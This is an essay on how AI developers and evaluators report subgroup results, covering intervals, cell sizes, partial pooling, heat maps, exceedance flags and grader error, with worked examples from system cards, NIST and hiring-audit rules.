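Developers usually publish subgroup results in a system card or model card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities and risks. Three recent examples are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. NIST (2025), a public evaluator, published results from ARIA, a pilot that used people and scripted prompts to test chatbots on everyday tasks. These four cases differ in useful ways, but they can't show how common each practice is.

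| Document | Results split by | Display | Intervals | Cell sizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Topic, deployment setting | Tables, bar charts | In many safety tables, undefined; labelled 95% on health charts | For some tests |
| OpenAI | Topic, users under 18, type of agent failure | Tables, charts | Labelled 95% for known jailbreaks; none for agent failures | None for agent failures |
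| Google DeepMind | Type of test, with one row for all languages | Table of changes from the previous model | None on the main safety result | None on the main safety result |
| NIST | Application, type of testing | Table, tree diagrams | None | Totals only |

### One score for many groups

Anthropic tested how its model handles harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. The main table pools the results across all policy areas and languages. The model responded harmlessly 94.67 per cent of the time through the programming interface that other companies build on, and 99.53 per cent of the time on Anthropic's chat site, where standing instructions guide its behaviour.

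The first figure is 1.67 points below that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic writes that most of the gap comes from requests about illegal substances, and that many of the responses it marked as harmful discouraged drug use. It doesn't report how much the score fell in that area, but if the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, the new model must have scored at least 13 points lower there.

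Anthropic reports only the average score, 94.0 per cent, on Global MMLU, a knowledge test in 42 languages from French to Yoruba. The model could have that average by scoring 94 in every language, or by scoring 95 in 41 languages and 53 in the other. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says the quality of the model's output varies by language.

BBQ, a test of social bias, covers age, race, gender, disability and other attributes, but the card has only two bias scores for each model, neither with an interval. A score is positive if the model's errors lean towards stereotypes and negative if they lean away, so opposite biases about age and race could cancel out. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an extreme example of such cancelling. In two equally large groups, 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose answer A. A model that predicts these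 shares the wrong way round is 60 points off for each group, but its overall prediction of 50 per cent is correct.

Anthropic's breakdown by deployment setting is more informative. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately 60 per cent of the time through the programming interface and 94 per cent on the chat site. A company planning to build a product on the interface needs the first number, which an average of the two would have hidden.

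### Margins without a meaning

Those two scores have margins of 14 and 7 points, which are not defined in the caption. If the conversations were independent, the score of 60 per cent comes from about 47 conversations if the margins are 95 per cent intervals, or about 12 if they are single standard errors.

Anthropic's election test suggests that the first reading is correct. The test used 300 harmful prompts, and the only model that failed exactly one of them has a margin of 0.66 points, close to what the usual formula gives for a 95 per cent interval. Anthropic labels the intervals on its health charts and could have labelled these too.

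The same table shows where the usual formula breaks down. A score of 99.67 per cent, plus or minus 0.66, extends above 100. Models with no failures have no margin at all, because the formula gives zero. But a model with a true failure rate of $r$ would still pass all $n$ prompts with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit for the failure rate:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

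With 300 prompts, the limit is 1 per cent, about the same as the limit implied by the printed margin for the model with one failure. The perfect scores are therefore much less certain than they look.

Anthropic also prints the best score in bold and underlines the second best, and notes that this formatting ignores the margin of error. The new model refused 90.3 per cent of malicious coding requests, and two earlier models each refused 90.7 per cent. Each figure comes from running 61 prompts ten times, so the difference is two or three responses out of 610.

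OpenAI's practice also varies within one card. It labels the intervals in its table of known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Its table of harmful mistakes by office agents splits them into seven types but has no intervals or cell sizes. For GPT-6 Astra, a policy of asking users for confirmation reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, while data leaks rose from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent. The fall in transactions would be within the margin of error with 300 independent runs in each setting, but well outside it with 3,000. Without the policy, four of the seven types have a rate of 0.0 per cent, which could mean none out of 30 or none out of 3,000.

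OpenAI states that it built many of its safety tests from difficult cases, so their error rates don't represent ordinary use. Even a precise score for conversations about eating disorders with users under 18 would describe an unusually hard set of conversations. Weighting such scores by each subgroup's share of deployment would not give the failure rate in real use.

Google DeepMind reports changes from the previous model instead of the scores themselves. Its main measure of text safety, on which lower is better, rose by 1.17 percentage points. Without the starting score, readers can't tell whether the measure more than doubled, as it would from 1% to 2.17%, or rose only slightly, as it would from 20% to 21.17%. DeepMind describes the two models' overall performance as similar.

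NIST's pilot scored three applications from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Each application did a different task, and NIST warns readers not to compare them. The scores are given to two decimal places, without uncertainty intervals. An appendix reports 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations, but not how many each score is based on.

Each application's overall score is the highest of its scores from three types of testing. The meal planner got 6.30 from scripted prompts, 3.39 from people trying to make it fail and 2.80 from ordinary testers, so its overall score is 6.30. The script for the meal planner's task had only eight prompts. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the risk, and the overstatement grows as the scores get noisier. NIST lists capturing uncertainty and carrying it through to the final scores as future work.

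### Dropping, merging and minimum sizes

Under New York City's rules for bias audits of hiring software, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each category by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected category. The auditor may leave out a category with less than 2 per cent of the data, but the published summary must then justify the exclusion and still give the category's number of applicants and selection rate.

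A group's percentage share of applicants is a poor guide to how precisely its selection rate is estimated. An auditor may exclude a group of 1,900 from an audit of 100,000 applicants, even though the margin of error for its selection rate is about 2 points at most. The auditor must keep a group of ten in an audit of 500, where the margin can be 31 points. The rules don't require an interval in either case.

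Excluding one group can also change the results for the others. Suppose the software selects 30 per cent of one large category, 24 per cent of another and 40 per cent of a tiny one. The second category's impact ratio is 0.6 with the tiny category included and 0.8 without it. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the exclusion removes the warning. Excluding the tiny category is sensible if its 40 per cent is two people out of five, but not if it is 760 out of 1,900.

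Merging small groups into "other" keeps their data, but the merged score mostly reflects the largest of them. If "other languages" contains 90 Arabic prompts with a score of 95 per cent and 10 Yoruba prompts with a score of 55 per cent, the merged score is 91 per cent. If the next test has 50 prompts in each language, the merged score drops to 75 per cent even though the system's score in each language is the same.

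A minimum sample size at least relates to precision, but the right minimum depends on what the evaluator is measuring. Thirty observations give a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points, which may be enough to notice that a speech recogniser fails half the time for some accent, but is nearly useless for rare failures. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 74 per cent chance of producing no failures in 30 prompts, and the report would then show a perfect score for that group. Strict minimums also hide many subgroups. A minimum of 25 would hide nearly half of the 32 in the diabetes data that Herlihy and colleagues used.

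### NIST's separate panel for uncertainty

NIST took a different approach in a figure summarising the report by Keller and colleagues. The figure compares ways of scoring several language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It has one pair of panels for benchmark accuracy and another for generalised accuracy. In each pair, the lower panel plots each model's estimated accuracy with a 95 per cent interval, and the upper panel plots only the widths of those intervals.

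The methods differ mainly in the width of their intervals, which is easy to see in the upper panels. The design is like adding a second map of interval widths, but readers have less searching to do because the widths are just above the estimates.

A panel of interval widths can't show whether two models differ. It also makes narrower intervals look better, but they are better only if they contain the true value as often as they should. NIST deals with this in the caption by defining the intervals and explaining which methods are valid for which kind of accuracy.

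Another of NIST's figures splits the same test by subject. Each question is a dot, placed by its estimated difficulty for the 22 models in the study. The chemistry questions tend to be harder than those in physics or biology. The dots also show how many questions each subject has and how much the subjects overlap in difficulty, which a table of three averages would not.

### What official guidance and rules ask for

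NIST has also drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. The agency invited comments until 31 March 2026.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft asks evaluators to quantify the uncertainty that comes from both the model's varying answers and the choice of questions. It also asks them to qualify their claims and to consider publishing results for each question alongside the averages. It lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers wanted the draft to also recommend reporting the worst outcomes and how severe failures are, because averages hide both.

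The results for each question would be the most valuable item on that list for subgroup analysis. If the evaluator labelled the questions by language or topic, anyone could group the results and calculate the missing intervals.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes nine national governments and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does not cover how to interpret results, but it advises evaluators to choose the number of questions and repeated runs by balancing statistical power against their budget.

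US medical-device rules are stricter for some products. One federal regulation covers medical image analysers, software that directs doctors to suspicious parts of a scan. It requires a test set with enough cases from important subgroups to estimate the device's performance in each, with a confidence interval. These subgroups include patients with other diseases and images from different equipment.

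The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no comparable wording. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to document each system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to serve, but it won't require an interval around that accuracy.

### Are there good reasons for simple tables?

A full breakdown can be too long to read. Anthropic's test of harmful requests has 112 combinations of language and policy area. The card compares five models, four of them in both deployment settings, so a complete table would have 1,008 scores. That length justifies a short table in the main text, but Anthropic could still publish the rest as a data file.

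Comparability is another common aim. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry lists it among the goals of shared reporting principles, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring different models' outputs in the same way. A common format can still include intervals, which readers need to judge whether two scores really differ. Scores from different cards may not be comparable anyway. Both Anthropic and OpenAI warn that results for older models can change as the tests change.

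In *Ilan Strauss and Tim O’Reilly ask* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, one researcher says that machine-learning practitioners avoid cross-validation partly because of the computing it needs. The same researcher had found that sampling noise in the test set was the largest source of variation in benchmark results. An evaluator can estimate that noise from existing results with almost no extra computing.

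Privacy is a stronger reason when the data describe real people. If an audit lists three applicants in a category and a selection rate of zero, anyone who knows that a particular person was one of the three also knows that person wasn't selected. The US Medicare programme forbids publishing counts of 1 to 10 patients to prevent such disclosures. New York's rule creates the risk by requiring audits to report the number and selection rate of even the smallest excluded groups. But a failure rate on prompts written by a developer's staff identifies nobody, so privacy can't justify leaving intervals out of most system cards.

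Developers may also worry about telling attackers which language their safeguards handle worst. That is a fair reason to withhold some details about harmful requests, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness. This concern doesn't apply to a knowledge test like Global MMLU, for which Anthropic also gives only the average.

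## Which display rules carry over to AI evaluations, and which do not?

A developer that published a score for each language, instead of one average, would still have to choose how to display the scores. Suppose a company counts its assistant's failures in tests across seven languages. It has run 400 tests in English but only five in Yoruba and none in Zulu.

The company estimates the true failure rates with a simple form of partial pooling. It starts by assuming that any language has a failure rate of around 10 per cent, and gives this assumption the weight of 40 tests with 4 failures. Statisticians call this a Beta(4, 36) prior. After $y$ failures in $n$ tests, the posterior distribution and its mean are

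$$\theta \mid y \sim \mathrm{Beta}(4+y,\; 36+n-y), \qquad \tilde\theta = \frac{4+y}{40+n}$$

| Language | Failures/tests | Raw rate | Posterior mean | Standard deviation (points) | 95% interval | Probability of exceeding 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 36/400 | 9% | 9.1% | 1.4 | 7–12% | under 0.1% |
| Spanish | 30/200 | 15% | 14.2% | 2.2 | 10–19% | 34% |
| Hindi | 5/50 | 10% | 10.0% | 3.1 | 5–17% | 7% |
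| Swahili | 5/20 | 25% | 15.0% | 4.6 | 7–25% | 47% |
| Welsh | 0/10 | 0% | 8.0% | 3.8 | 2–17% | 5% |
| Yoruba | 2/5 | 40% | 13.3% | 5.0 | 5–25% | 34% |
| Zulu | 0/0 | – | 10.0% | 4.7 | 3–21% | 14% |

### Four displays of the same results

A heat map colours each box of a table by its value. On a heat map of the raw rates, Yoruba is the darkest box and Welsh the palest. But Yoruba's rate would have halved with one fewer failure, and a single extra failure in Welsh would have raised its rate to Hindi's.

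The colours vary much less in a heat map of the posterior means, because the values run only from 8 to 15 per cent. Zulu, which nobody has tested, has the same colour as Hindi and so looks average.

An interval plot is better only if it also gives the counts. Zulu's interval is slightly narrower than Yoruba's because the two failures in Yoruba raised its estimate towards values where the posterior distribution is wider. A reader who saw only the intervals would think the company knew more about Zulu than about Yoruba.

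Exceedance probabilities are useful for deciding what to do, but they should be shown with the test counts. In both Spanish and Yoruba, there is a 34 per cent chance that the failure rate is above 15 per cent. In Spanish, 200 tests have shown that the rate is close to 15 per cent, so the company should start investigating the failures, whereas in Yoruba it mostly needs to run more tests.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the sampling error. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test in which a language model ranked the CVs of equally qualified white and Black men. The impact ratio fell below 0.8 in 55 per cent of the rankings, but below 0.67 in only 21 per cent. Sampling error moved either figure by little more than a percentage point. The threshold should therefore be based on something outside the results,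 such as a promise to customers. A Chilean health study, *Multi-Scale Multivariate Models for Small Area Health Survey Data*, used the estimated national prevalence of each condition as the threshold, which was 9.4 per cent for diabetes.

### A heat map has the choropleth map's fault

The artefacts that Gelman and Price described as geographical are caused by unequal sample sizes. Counties only make the problem easier to see, because the small ones cluster together. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, found the same problem in a newspaper's list of the English hospital trusts with the highest and lowest death rates. They reanalysed the figures for 152 trusts and found the pattern that chance alone would produce, with more variation among small trusts than large ones.

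The same thing happens to a grid of AI results. If the true failure rates of 1,000 cells follow the company's prior, about 143 cells have a true rate above 15 per cent. With five tests per cell, a heat map of raw rates shows 394 cells above 15 per cent, but only 91 of those have a true rate that high. A heat map of posterior means shows 13 cells above 15 per cent, 7 of them correctly. With 400 tests per cell, both maps show roughly the right number.

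On a grid that mixes barely tested and well-tested cells, the dark boxes will therefore be mostly barely tested cells on the raw map and mostly well-tested cells on the posterior map. If the columns are languages and the company has tested some languages much more than others, readers will see dark and pale stripes that look like a finding about languages.

A choropleth map shows where places are, but the rows of a heat map usually have no natural order, so the evaluator can create or break up a dark block by rearranging them. For up to about fifty cells, an interval plot with counts works better. A heat map makes more sense for a grid like Anthropic's 16 policy areas and seven languages, where readers want to see whether a whole row or column is bad. It should fade or mark the cells with few tests.

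### Intervals, counts and untested cells

The rule to show intervals and counts matters even more for AI evaluations than for surveys, because evaluation cells can be tiny. The rule also needs more detail for AI evaluations. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist under which authors should state which sources of variation their error bars cover and how they calculated them. Under the checklist, they should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

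The choice of interval method matters a great deal in the smallest cells. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. For Welsh, all ten results are successes, so every resample contains only successes and the bootstrap interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 0. *meval* (2025), a software package for subgroup analysis, attaches an interval to every result and uses the Wilson formula for measures such as accuracy. That formula gives 0 to 28 per cent for Welsh and 12 to 77 per cent for Yoruba.

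The company's model gives Yoruba an interval of 5 to 25 per cent. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the prior, so the caption should state that the prior carries the weight of 40 tests. Otherwise an evaluator can draw a firm conclusion from very little data. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives a simulated example with two models that differ only on a task with 200 questions. The data alone were not enough to tell them apart. A Bayesian analysis correctly identified the better one, but its priors had the weight of about 4,000 questions per task and already favoured that model.

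The rule for marking untested cells should be stricter for AI evaluations than for surveys. MRP can use a state's region and past vote to estimate opinion in a state with no respondents, but the estimate for untested Zulu contains no information about Zulu. An evaluator could add predictors, such as how much Zulu text the developer used in training, but until they do, the cell should be blank and labelled "not tested".

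Leaving out every small cell would be a mistake, though. The *meval* package lets users set a minimum group size, and a minimum of ten would remove Yoruba and its two failures from the results.

### Comparing cells and comparing models

The rule to compare groups by their differences clearly carries over to AI evaluations. The intervals for the assistant's failure rate in English (7 to 12 per cent) and Spanish (10 to 19 per cent) overlap, but the estimated difference is 5.1 points, and the probability that the assistant fails more often in Spanish is about 98 per cent. The estimated difference between Swahili and English is larger, at 5.9 points, but the probability that the assistant fails more often in Swahili is only about 90 per cent.

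AI evaluators have an advantage here because they can give two assistants the same questions. Suppose an old version fails 30 of 200 questions and a new one fails 24, with 18 questions that both fail. If the evaluator treats the two sets of results as separate samples, the 3-point improvement has a margin of error of 6.7 points. Comparing the answers question by question reduces the margin to 4.1 points.

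Comparisons between languages are harder because the questions may differ. Suppose the assistant fails 5 per cent of easy questions and 25 per cent of hard ones, whatever the language. If 80 per cent of the English questions are easy and all the Swahili ones are hard, the expected failure rates are 9 per cent for English and 25 per cent for Swahili, the same as the raw rates in the table. Neither interval would show that the gap came from the mix of questions. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends stating causal assumptions alongside such comparisons and using weighted estimates to adjust for differences between the groups. The evaluator could weight both languages to the same mix of easy and hard questions.

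Showing the results of several models is also worthwhile, because readers can see which figures depend on the prior. If the company gives its prior the weight of 10 tests instead of 40, the estimate for Yoruba rises from 13 to 20 per cent, while the estimate for English barely changes. The estimate for Zulu stays at 10 per cent, but only because both priors have the same mean. Agreement between models is weak evidence when they share an assumption, as with the pollsters of 2024.

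British voters could at least compare projections from seven firms, but readers of AI evaluations seldom have a second set of results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in about half of cases. One evaluator cannot reveal that kind of disagreement by fitting several statistical models.

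### Flagging bad cells

A company with hundreds of cells will want software to pick out the ones that need attention. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest flagging a topic if its estimated share of good answers is below 70 per cent and its 95 per cent interval is narrower than 10 points. They describe both numbers as illustrative. Their aim is to find the topics where improvements would most raise overall quality.

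Requiring a narrow interval defeats much of the purpose of flagging. In the seven-language example, a rule that flagged estimates above 12 per cent with intervals narrower than 10 points would flag Spanish but miss Swahili and Yoruba. Similarly, if a topic has 100 representative ratings and half are good, its interval runs from about 40 to 60 per cent. The topic is almost certainly below the target of 70, but the 10-point limit would prevent it from being flagged. With the same share of good answers, it would need about 385 ratings to meet that limit.

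A topic with few ratings may still have many users, so the rule can miss problems that affect many people. It would also rarely work with the paper's best model, whose interval for all topics together was 34 points wide in the main test. Single topics usually have wider intervals than the average of them all.

Exceedance probabilities make a better flag. For disease maps, Richardson and colleagues recommend flagging areas where the probability of above-normal risk is greater than a cut-off between 70 and 80 per cent. If a normal failure rate is 10 per cent, the probabilities of an above-normal rate are 98 per cent for Spanish, 87 per cent for Swahili and 73 per cent for Yoruba. A cut-off of 70 per cent flags all three languages, but one of 80 per cent drops Yoruba. Using the rule here goes beyond their advice, because they found it reasonably sensitive in areas with around 20 expected cases,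 and the expected number of failures in five tests at the normal rate is only 0.5.

Zulu, at 44 per cent, is not flagged under either cut-off. If the prior is centred on the normal rate, an untested cell will never be flagged, so untested cells need a separate list.

### When nobody knows the mix of users

Poststratification requires deployment shares, which the operator may keep secret and which can change within weeks. An outside evaluator can respond by showing the overall result under several plausible sets of shares:

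| Assumed use of the assistant | Estimated overall failure rate | Standard deviation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English 80%, Spanish 10%, the rest 2% each | 9.8% | 1.1 |
| All seven languages equal | 11.4% | 1.4 |
| Swahili 50%, English 30%, the rest 4% each | 12.4% | 2.3 |

A Kenyan company that wants to use the assistant can look at the last row and ignore the others. Even without knowing the shares, a reader can tell that the overall estimate must lie between 8 and 15 per cent, the lowest and highest estimates in the table of languages. Marbach's ranges for incomplete census tables work on the same principle. The overall estimate also depends more on the prior when more of the use is in untested languages. If half of all use were in Zulu, which is untested, half the weight in the overall estimate would fall on an assumed value.

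For three categories, a single picture can show every possible weighting. Longjohn and colleagues draw a triangle in which each corner gives all the weight to one category and each point inside is a different mix. They colour each point by the model that leads under that mix, and leave it grey if the top two are too close to separate. They tried this on a benchmark of 19 image tasks, simulating individual answers to match the published scores. A model that came sixth on the plain average led when most of the weight was on tasks such as judging an object's orientation or distance. Every ranking based on an average depends on an unstated choice of weights. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) likewise cites research showing that conclusions from benchmarks changed with the assumed mix of prompts.

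Operators can measure each topic's share of conversations themselves, and they have to keep measuring it. Morandi and Viswanathan propose comparing each new batch of conversations with an earlier one and regrouping the topics when the shares have changed too much. They have not yet tested this check on real traffic.

### No election, but more tests

The rule to state past error is the hardest to transfer, because nothing reveals an assistant's true failure rate in Yoruba the way an election reveals the true vote. But the evaluator can take a large cell, hide most of its data and compare the statistical model's estimate from the rest with the full result, as Herlihy and colleagues did with hospital admissions. If the company kept only five of its 200 Spanish tests at a time, the model's estimates would average 10.6 per cent, about 4 points below the full result. The company could print that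 error next to the figures for Yoruba.

The same exercise with English would give an average of 9.9 per cent, less than a point off. The estimate is close because English's failure rate is near the prior mean, so a company that used only its largest cell would overstate its accuracy. Large cells may also differ from small ones in ways that matter, and thinning can't detect an error that also affects the full data. The company would get a better record of its accuracy by returning to the sparse cells later. Once it has run 100 tests in Yoruba, for example, it can publish how far off its earlier estimate of 13 per cent was.

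Evaluators can also get more data where they need it, which pollsters mostly can't. With 50 tests and a failure rate of 15 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 points. The company could bring Swahili, Welsh, Yoruba and Zulu up to 50 tests each by running 165 more in total, fewer than it has already run in Spanish. If the company can afford these tests, running them is better than any display of the existing results.

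But the company needs new questions rather than repeated runs of the old ones, and someone who knows Yoruba has to write or check them. More questions of the same kind may also add little, as Hardy and colleagues found for rankings of language models. They calculated that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

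### Errors in grading and choices of cell

In a poll, the respondent's answer is the data. In many AI evaluations, another AI system decides whether an answer counts as a failure, and it makes mistakes. If the grader catches a share $s$ of real failures and correctly passes a share $c$ of good answers, the expected failure rate in the results is

$$r = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 9 per cent in both English and Yoruba, and the grader catches 90 per cent of failures in both. If it correctly passes 95 per cent of good answers in English but only 80 per cent in Yoruba, the measured failure rates will be about 13 and 26 per cent. More tests would only narrow the intervals around these wrong rates. To correct them, people can regrade a sample in each language to estimate $s$ and $c$, then solve the equation for $\theta$. This requires enough human grading in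 Yoruba to estimate the grader's accuracy, so the smallest cells remain the most expensive to estimate accurately.

An AI developer can also split or merge its cells after seeing the results, whereas counties are defined before the survey. Taken separately, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu have estimated failure rates of 15.0, 13.3 and 10.0 per cent, and none has more than a 47 per cent chance of exceeding 15 per cent. If the company merges them into "African languages", the combined cell has 7 failures in 25 tests, an estimated failure rate of 16.9 per cent and a 64 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. Either grouping is defensible, so the company should choose one before testing and publish the result of each question.

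### Can shrinkage hide a dangerous cell?

Suppose the assistant actually fails 40 per cent of the time in Yoruba. The company's model estimates 13 per cent, and Yoruba's box on the heat map is paler than Spanish's. No result from five tests could have revealed the problem. Even if the assistant had failed all five, the estimate would have been 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval ending at 33, because the prior gives a failure rate above 40 per cent a probability of about 7 in a million.

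This is the best argument against partial pooling in safety evaluations, and researchers in other fields share the concern. *Spatial Epidemiology* discusses a map of adult leukaemia in the English West Midlands, where the raw rates varied more than threefold. Smoothing removed all the extremes, most of which were in rural areas, which raises the question of how many truly dangerous places it might hide. *Fixed Effects Modelling for Provider Mortality Outcomes* cites similar warnings about models that shrink the estimated differences between hospitals.

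Raw rates avoid this problem but create many false alarms. Among the 1,000 cells with five tests each, the raw map caught 91 of the 143 bad ones, while the posterior means caught only 7, but the raw map also raised 303 false alarms. A company that investigated every flagged cell would waste most of its effort, and its staff might soon stop taking the map seriously.

A different prior can do better than either. Suppose the company allows that one language in twenty may be unlike the rest, with a failure rate equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Five failures in five tests would then give an estimate of 85 per cent instead of 20, and Yoruba's two failures would give 16 per cent instead of 13. The estimates for the large cells would hardly change. But every cell with at least two failures in five tests would now have an estimate above 15 per cent. If the original prior was right,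 91 cells would be flagged, of which only 33 are really bad.

Looking at the whole posterior distribution also helps. In simulations by Richardson and colleagues, the posterior mean for areas with triple the normal risk was typically about half the true value. Their rule based on exceedance probability still detected nearly all of these areas, even with few expected cases.

Shrinkage is a good way to estimate a failure rate, but the company should investigate every failure of the worst kinds, however low the estimated rate. If the assistant tells someone in Yoruba to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, that answer needs investigation whether the company has run five tests or five thousand. So the display should keep the raw count next to the pooled estimate, and a report on severe harms should describe each failure.

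### Has anyone tested these displays on readers?

No published experiment seems to have tested intervals, heat maps or exceedance probabilities on people reading AI evaluations by subgroup. The reasons for using them here come from statistics and from studies of other charts and maps.

*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiments, in which over 1,500 people chose which of two AI models to invest money with. In the main experiment, one model earned the same return for men and women, and the other earned more on average but favoured one gender. People chose the fair model more often when they read the returns as text than when they saw them in a bar chart. They also avoided a model labelled as biased, even when it was the fairer one. Presentation affects decisions about subgroups, but every display in these experiments showed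 only averages, with no uncertainty.

Two proposals for standard formats don't test whether readers understand uncertainty. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) collected responses from 235 people to a one-page card on an AI system's risks and benefits and to a longer report. Developers gave the card a usability score of 67 and the report 59, but people can find a card easy to use and still misjudge how certain its contents are. Wilson and colleagues propose a report card that does cover uncertainty, but they leave testing it to future work.

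The safety benchmark paper *AILuminate* (2025) lists ways its benchmark could mislead people, including scores presented without uncertainty and users who don't understand the visual display. One suggested remedy is to keep improving the disclaimers until users can explain the benchmark's limitations themselves.

Some intended readers may never see the display. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about public rankings of language models. Five had known little or nothing about the rankings, and seven chose models mainly on other people's recommendations. Eight people from one university's network can't represent the field, but their answers are a reason to test displays on people with a real choice to make. An experiment could simulate languages with known failure rates, show each group of participants a different display,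 and ask which language they would fix first and where they would run the next hundred tests.
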